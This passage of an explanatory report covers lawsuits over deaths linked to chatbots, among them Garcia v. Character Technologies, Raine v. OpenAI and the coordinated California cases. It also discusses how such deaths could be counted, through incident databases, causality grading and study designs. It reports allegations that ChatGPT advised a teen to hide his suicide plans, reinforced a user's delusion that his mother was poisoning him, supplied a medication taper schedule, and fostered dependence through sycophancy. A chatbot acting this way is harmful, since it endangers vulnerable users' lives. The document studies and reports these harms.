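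These rules suit some chatbot cases better than others. Stein-Erik Soelberg was deluded, so his estate can plausibly argue that he could not control what he did. Adam Raine wrote about suicide for months, which looks less like an uncontrollable impulse, so his family has more reason to rely on foreseeability. That should be one of their easier points to prove, because OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users discuss suicide each week, and the Raines allege that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

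But Lighthouse was a facility with a person in its care, and OpenAI will probably argue that it had no such relationship with Adam. It could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, in which parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their son before he died by suicide. In 1988 the California Supreme Court refused to require counsellors who are not therapists to refer suicidal people to professionals.

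The families' best answer is that ChatGPT did more than fail to refer someone for help. A pastor who doesn't suggest a psychiatrist has failed to prevent a suicide, but a pastor who advises a boy to hide his suicide plans from his parents may have helped to cause it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only Garcia's claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because any outrageous conduct was directed at Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, and not at her.

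Florida also limits the duty to prevent suicide to people with custody or control, and Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell. Conway still found a duty because, if the allegations were true, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. Other families could use this reasoning, though it doesn't bind other courts.

#### Product or expression?

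Product liability normally covers things, not ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating what they picked. The court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

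In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction between a chatbot's design and its words illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He has a point, since a tendency to agree with suicidal users is a design choice that reaches them only as words.

The distinction also makes causation harder to prove. Garcia complained that the app did not check ages, but she also said it was rated suitable for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Sewell was 14, so even a perfect age check would have given him the same app unless the company had also raised the minimum age or made a safer version for teenagers.

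#### Are a chatbot's words free speech?

The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway let them assert their users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She wanted an explanation of why words strung together by an LLM express something.

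Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks the real question is who the speaker is. If a higher court agreed with him, winning would be harder for families but still possible. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with suicide after he had stopped. The court rejected her free-speech defence and accepted that her words had caused his death.

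Carter's case also bears on causation. Her boyfriend had interrupted his suicide attempt, and he resumed it after she told him to. Few of the published chatbot logs show such a clear link between a message and a suicide attempt.

#### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that they had settled, and the court closed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that they had 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the suit. The court later extended that deadline.

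The settlement leaves the cause of Sewell's death undecided. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the release of internal documents. A family may accept because a trial would take years and make a child's private messages public. Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning on speech and products.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of its dangers. In its answer that November, OpenAI said a full reading of Adam's chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

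One of OpenAI's defences is that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms, which prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. In California, misuse of a product normally defeats a claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI trains its models to respond to suicidal users, so it would struggle to argue that it did not expect any. The defence may work better as an argument for reducing damages, as in the Lighthouse case.

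OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT. Evidence of his earlier suicidal thoughts supports OpenAI on cause in fact, because it makes it more likely that he would have died anyway. But if he told ChatGPT about those thoughts, the evidence supports his parents on foreseeability. A company also can't escape liability just because the person it harmed was unusually vulnerable.

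OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times. If he ignored those messages, OpenAI can argue that he would have ignored better ones. The family can reply that the referrals failed because ChatGPT kept talking to him afterwards, and that he would have found it harder to ignore a version that ended the conversation or alerted someone.

#### One judge for many cases

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists actions first filed in Los Angeles as well as San Francisco. The plaintiffs' motion for coordination, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed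 eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

Coordination puts pretrial work before one judge, who can decide shared questions once, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. The judge can't decide causation for all the cases at once, because each family will need evidence about their relative's illness, relationships and last days. A verdict for the Raines would not prove that ChatGPT killed anyone else.

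Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported from a July hearing that there were about two dozen suits, with lawyers expecting at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. The cases were still pending on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiled the father of Mathias Habib.

Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) mentions jury verdicts in New Mexico and California in March that held social media companies responsible for harm to young users. The verdicts suggest that jurors will accept an argument about harmful design, but a suicide raises the question of superseding cause much more directly.

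#### When a user kills someone else

The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son are both suing over the deaths, hers in California state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because it overlapped with hers. Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", Courthouse News reported.

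Seeborg treated the causes of the murder and the suicide as separate questions, though he did not rule on causation, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. This is sensible because ChatGPT's support for Soelberg's belief that his mother was poisoning him bears directly on the murder, whereas he might have killed himself because of the same delusions or out of horror at what he had done.

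In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Someone else's deliberate crime can also be a superseding cause, so foreseeability may decide that case too.

### Can a chatbot practise medicine without a licence?

The parents of Bowen Wan, who died after reducing her epilepsy medicine, argue that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence. California makes it a crime to diagnose or treat patients without one. The argument would then run roughly as follows:

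1. A schedule for reducing one patient's dose of a prescription drug is treatment, unlike a general article about the drug.
2. Only a licensed person may provide treatment.
3. The licensing law exists to protect patients from incompetent care, which is the kind of harm that Wan suffered.
4. OpenAI therefore broke a safety law, and the court should presume that it was negligent.

Lawyers call the last step negligence per se. Four of the eight cases in the coordination motion used some version of it, and Conway let Garcia base such a claim on a Florida law about sexual conduct towards children online.

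The theory would help establish duty and breach. It would also make it harder for OpenAI to rely on its statement that ChatGPT doesn't replace a doctor, since an unlicensed surgeon could not excuse himself with a similar notice. OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT provides information, as a medical book does, although a book doesn't ask about a reader's symptoms and adjust the plan.

The theory is much less useful for proving causation, because advice isn't dangerous just because it comes from someone without a licence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that she still had to prove that he had treated her without proper skill, though the state later changed this rule by statute. Wan's parents would still have to show that the taper probably caused the fatal event, and that she would not have stopped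 the drug without ChatGPT.

### Suits by states and the federal inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. The attorneys general coordinated, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits do not reflect eight independent investigations.

According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy to make people dependent on its models, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

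The states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, because a consumer protection suit usually depends on whether the company misled people. A false safety claim can be illegal even if nobody was hurt. As in the Lokken case, the court could rule for the plaintiffs without deciding what caused any of the deaths.

The same is true of the inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a violation. The evidence could still matter to families if it shows what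 a company knew about the danger and when.

### Laws against blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a hospital could not defend itself by saying that its AI scribe had invented a diagnosis on its own.

Under the law, companies can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. OpenAI relies mainly on arguments like these in the Raine case, so the law would probably change little there.

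Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. People injured by a violation can sue. The law should make it easier for them to prove that a company did something wrong, but they must still show that the violation caused their injury.

### Why the families in Minab can rarely sue

Relatives of people killed in a mistaken air strike usually lose in court before a judge examines causation. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the US government, but excludes claims arising from wartime combat or in a foreign country. Both exclusions apply to the Minab strike. Courts may also refuse to review a decision to attack. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory destroyed by American cruise missiles, ruling that whether the strike was justified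 was a political question.

The closest precedent is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, families of people killed sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people a military attacks, even by mistake, and that suits against the contractors would undermine this rule.

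Contractors have a second protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court limited suits over the design of military equipment when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The case concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in his helicopter after it crashed.

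This second protection may apply more readily to Palantir's Maven than to Anthropic's Claude, because the military may have set detailed requirements for Maven, whereas Anthropic designed Claude mainly for general use. But a court that followed *Koohi* would probably dismiss a claim against either company without deciding whether the second protection applies. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the targeting records, which would leave the families unable to show what, if anything, Claude wrote.

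The Pentagon can make condolence payments to civilians, but they are voluntary. The families of Flight 655's passengers received money through a 1996 settlement of a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for them without admitting liability. Iran had relied partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended, so a similar case over Minab would be harder for it to bring.

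## Can the deaths be counted?

Nobody can yet count the deaths that language models have caused. The existing tallies are collections of news stories, allegations and lawsuits, so each total depends heavily on what its compilers chose to include. Doctors and regulators face the same problem with suspected drug reactions. Their methods could work for chatbots too, but only if AI companies share their records.

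### Four tallies

| Tally | What gets in | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A public allegation that an AI system of any kind played an important part in harm or near harm | No usable total, because one entry can cover many deaths or none |
| OECD monitor | News that an AI model classifies as describing actual or possible harm from AI | No usable total, because many entries repeat the same events |
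| A volunteer-edited online encyclopedia's list of deaths linked to chatbots | A death in which a news report or lawsuit mentions a chatbot | 41 in late 2026, if we add up the entries |
| Coordinated California suits against OpenAI | Someone sues over harm from ChatGPT | Unknown. There were 33 suits by 1 December 2026, not all over deaths |

The AI Incident Database has the most careful rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is close to the fourth test above, but editors apply it to allegations without trying to settle whether every allegation is true. Editors should add a later article or lawsuit about the same event to the existing entry, but they may list a series of events both as one entry and separately, so adding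 up the deaths could count some people twice.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to search the database and count American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found two entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of those 12 were about individuals; three were safety tests and three were general stories, such as OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The LLM estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, nearly all of them from two of the general stories.

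The same researchers found 85 matching entries for the two years in the OECD monitor. After they removed general stories and duplicates, four individual cases remained. The encyclopedia's list has at least nine American suicides for 2025 alone, though some became public only in 2026. So most of the OECD monitor's matching entries were not separate cases, and it still missed most of the known deaths.

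The encyclopedia's 41 deaths include 18 suicides and 19 people killed by someone else, eight of them at Tumbler Ridge. In another entry, prosecutors say that a suspect asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body before two students disappeared. If so, he may already have decided to kill them when he asked. The list leaves out air strikes and insurance denials. Different people compile LLMDeathCount, whose total was 23 in March, so the difference between the two totals doesn't show that deaths nearly doubled.

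Lawsuits are easier to count than deaths, but reporters disagreed even about the first batch in California. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 and called them all wrongful death suits, which was wrong because three of the eight suits in the original motion were not over deaths. The figure of 33 comes from The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

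One event can also produce several suits. The law firm Edelson filed seven in federal court over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and at least one plaintiff is a girl who survived (Edelson, 2026).

### How Minab became a data point

The OECD monitor relies on news reports, and AI models do most of the sorting. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that nobody independently verifies the information. An entry on the school strike, OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, shows what can go wrong:

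1. The software grouped six Italian articles from 18 and 19 March 2026 as one event. Five were about other matters, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Only one, an essay on "red lines" for AI, seems to have linked Claude to a fatal targeting error.
2. An AI model wrote a summary, which states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error and that 165 to 180 civilians died.
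3. Each article got its own label, and the event took the most common one. Three of the six were "hazards", meaning that harm was possible but had not happened, so the whole entry became a hazard.

The entry therefore lists death as the type of harm but also states that no harm has occurred. A researcher searching for deaths could attribute up to 180 to Claude, but a search limited to actual incidents would find none. Anyone copying the number into a spreadsheet would probably leave out the word "reportedly". The monitor writes its summaries when it adds an event, so the leaks from the Pentagon's review six months later would not normally change this summary.

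Another entry, the OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, attributes civilian deaths, including those at the school, to Maven. It mentions no language model and is labelled an "incident". Adding the two entries together would count the same children twice.

Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes a much better way to count the dead. The group spent months checking identities, named 157 people and put the total between 157 and 168. That is strong evidence of how many people died, but a list of names can't show what software the planners used.

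### Why the lists are both too long and too short

The lists overcount deaths because they include allegations, duplicates and people who would have died anyway. They also miss deaths, because a death is listed only if someone finds the chat log, sees that it matters and tells a reporter or a lawyer. A family that finds the log may want to keep it private.

Some deaths are also more likely to make the news than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), these databases also favour sudden, alarming events that end up in court and miss harm that builds up slowly. A suicide after a shocking conversation is therefore more likely to be recorded than a death from a heart attack that a chatbot mistook for heartburn.

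These errors don't cancel out. Suppose a list has 40 deaths, and chatbots caused 15 of them plus 200 that nobody reported. The list wrongly includes 25 deaths, and its total is still far too low. If chatbots instead caused only five of the 40 and ten unreported deaths, the total is too high. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a lower limit on harm. This is reasonable for harmful replies, which are visible in the logs, but a list of alleged deaths can include more deaths than chatbots caused.

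Trends in the lists are unreliable too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports increase when AI gets more attention, and that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Some incidents are also added long after they happen, so last year's total will keep growing. The AI Incident Database added Scott Winters's embolism in July 2026, a year after it happened, because he had only just sued.

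Even an accurately measured rise in harm may not mean that chatbots have become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, bad replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of conversations with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%. Both shares are probably too high, because they come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. The fall in the share is more believable than the total numbers of bad replies, since the same bias affects both years.

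Incident reports still have other uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists finding new risks and preventing repeat incidents among them. A developer can sometimes learn what to fix from a single well-documented log.

### How medicine handles suspected drug reactions

Drug safety monitoring starts with spontaneous reports, which doctors or patients can file about a suspected reaction without having to prove that the drug caused it. A cluster of similar reports is called a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. Assessors then grade individual cases, and researchers test the suspicion in controlled studies.

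The closest equivalent to spontaneous reports for chatbots comes from the Human Line Project, a support group with an online form for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone they know. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, four of which described suicides. In most accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. The timing could be a signal, because OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and extended ChatGPT's memory across chats in April, but the number of users was also growing during this period.

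The clinicians who read the reports always agreed on whether a report described a suicide. They agreed in 84% of reports on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, but that is only moderately better than chance. The researchers call their results preliminary signal detection and do not claim to have shown causation.

To grade cases, many assessors use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which runs the WHO's drug monitoring programme. It has six categories, described in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*:

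| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and the patient improved after stopping the drug. The reaction is a recognised one and, if a test was necessary, returned with the drug |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
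| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data, or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it |

### Grading two deaths

For example, we can treat ChatGPT's advice as the suspected drug and grade the deaths of Adam Raine and of Bowen Wan, who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine.

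| | Bowen Wan | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the timing fit? | Yes. Her parents say her seizures returned as the dose fell, and she died around the end of the taper | Yes. ChatGPT advised him to hide his plans about two weeks before he died |
| Could something else explain the death? | Yes. Sudden death also occurs in people with epilepsy who take their medicine | Yes. OpenAI says his suicidal thoughts began years earlier, and he had other troubles |
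| Did stopping the exposure help? | Unknown. She died before anyone restored her dose | Unknown. He was still using ChatGPT when he died |
| Grade | Possible | Possible |

Wan's case is closer to "probable". Expert evidence that the taper made sudden death several times more likely could raise that grade, though it would still be unclear whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. A cautious assessor might call both cases "conditional" until the trials produce more evidence. A death with no surviving chat log would usually be "unassessable".

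A suicide can hardly ever be graded "certain", because nobody can observe whether the person would have improved without the chatbot. It could still be graded "probable" if assessors adapted the scale. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, a review of a non-drug treatment, required improvement after stopping treatment only when that criterion applied. It counted every event graded "possible" or higher. A tally of chatbot deaths would include both Wan and Raine with that threshold, but neither if it started at "probable".

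Grades can't be added up to make a death toll either. If assessors grade ten deaths as "possible", the chatbot may have caused one of them or nine.

### Studies that could estimate attributable deaths

There are several ways to estimate how many people would have died without the chatbot, but they all depend heavily on data that AI companies hold.

| Design | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
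| Linking usage records to death records | Who used which model, when and how much, with dates and causes of death | AI companies and death registries |
| Case-control study | Chatbot use by people who died and by similar people who did not | AI companies, coroners, families and volunteers |
| Outage | Exact times of the outage, and deaths by day or hour | AI companies, coroners and death registries |
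| Model withdrawal | Which users lost the model and when, with later deaths | AI companies and death registries |

Researchers could link records by matching a company's users with a death registry, then compare death rates between groups. At the world's average suicide rate, about 900 out of ten million users would die by suicide in a year. That number would typically vary by about 30 by chance, so a study could detect a 10% increase (90 deaths) but not a 1% increase (nine deaths). Heavy users also differ from other people in ways that affect their risk, as described earlier.

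Privacy makes this design difficult. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) proposes that companies share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. That would help researchers find warning signs, but nobody can match an anonymous user with a death certificate. A trusted body, such as a national statistics office, would have to link users' records to death certificates before removing the names.

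**Case-control studies** start with the deaths, so hundreds of cases can be enough. Suppose 60 of 500 people who died by suicide had discussed their despair with a chatbot in the previous month, as had 120 of 2,000 similar living people. The odds of such use are 60/440 among the dead and 120/1,880 among the living, so the odds ratio is about 2.1. If chatbots caused the whole difference, they would account for about 32 of the 500 deaths.

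But the true number could also be zero, because despair leads people both to chatbots and to suicide. Researchers should therefore match people by the severity of their depression. They should also use company logs where possible, because a grieving family is likely to search a phone more thoroughly than a volunteer would search their own.

Researchers could compare suicides during a ChatGPT outage with those at the same time in other weeks, because an outage cuts off all users at once, whatever their state of mind. But outages are short. Among a billion users, about ten would die by suicide in an average hour, so a ten-hour outage would cover about 100 deaths, and a 1% effect would change that number by one. Some users would also switch to another chatbot, and others might be distressed to lose one they relied on.

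**Model withdrawals** last longer. In August 2025 OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so researchers could compare how death rates changed among its former users who paid and those who didn't. The two groups are different kinds of people, but if their death rates had moved together before August and diverged afterwards, that would be some evidence about the withdrawal's effect.

A random rollout would be better still. If OpenAI gave a new safety feature to a randomly chosen half of its users a few months before the rest, the two halves would be alike in everything else, as in the tax-letter study of health insurance. Deaths would still be rare, so the study would need to include tens of millions of people. The company would also need to let outsiders check the results.

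These designs are less useful for war, where investigators mainly need the targeting records. In clinics, researchers can run ordinary trials, as they did at Penda Health.

### What companies have to report

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to report annually to the state from 1 July 2027. The reports will include how many times an operator referred users to crisis services, but not how many users died. A rise in referrals will also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users are in danger or that the software has become better at detecting them.

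The EU AI Act comes closer to a duty to report deaths. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. A similar duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software, was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gives the deadlines for reports as 2 to 15 days; the limit for a death is 10 days. The Act does not cover military systems, so it would not require a report on a strike like the one at Minab.

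These reports could be much more informative than news stories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies for the chain of events and, as far as possible, the outputs that led to the incident. But Mengesha and colleagues say the authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's separate law on frontier models, and a New York law that starts in 2027, cover only catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control, so a single suicide would not normally count.

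A company also can't report a death it doesn't know about. OpenAI can't tell a user who has died from one who has stopped using ChatGPT. Reiter suggests that governments should make it easy for users to report harm directly, perhaps through existing product-safety systems. This would help count the deaths that families know about, and linking records could uncover some of the others.

### Should lives saved count against deaths caused?

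A gross count is the number of deaths that language models caused, and a net count subtracts the deaths they prevented. Case lists are attempts at a gross count, while attributable deaths are a net figure, so the two can differ widely even if both are right.

The argument for a net count is that people care about whether they and their families will live. If a chatbot causes 40 deaths a year and prevents 300, banning it would lead to 260 more deaths a year. Nobody can name the people it saves, but they matter as much as the people whose deaths it causes. A gross count could lead a government to ban something that does far more good than harm.

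There are also good arguments against relying on a net count:

- Saving one person does not make up for killing another. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still responsible if she carelessly kills one.
- A net count can hide deaths that were easy to prevent. If a better-designed chatbot would cause five deaths and still prevent 300, then 35 of the 40 deaths are avoidable, however good the overall balance is.
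- The benefits and harms may affect different groups. A chatbot could help many adults with their health and make a few suicidal teenagers worse.
- Companies have an interest in large estimates of lives saved, and these are as hard to check as estimates of deaths caused.

Whether the net effect or the gross count is more useful depends on the decision. A health ministry deciding whether people should have access to a chatbot at all needs the net effect. A court deciding whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death should not reduce the damages on the grounds that ChatGPT helped someone else. An engineer deciding what to fix needs the gross count, preferably broken down by cause.

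Adding up deaths across fields makes much less sense. A chatbot that persuades someone in Ohio to see a doctor does not help a child in Minab, and the military could stop using a language model to choose targets without taking that chatbot away from anyone.
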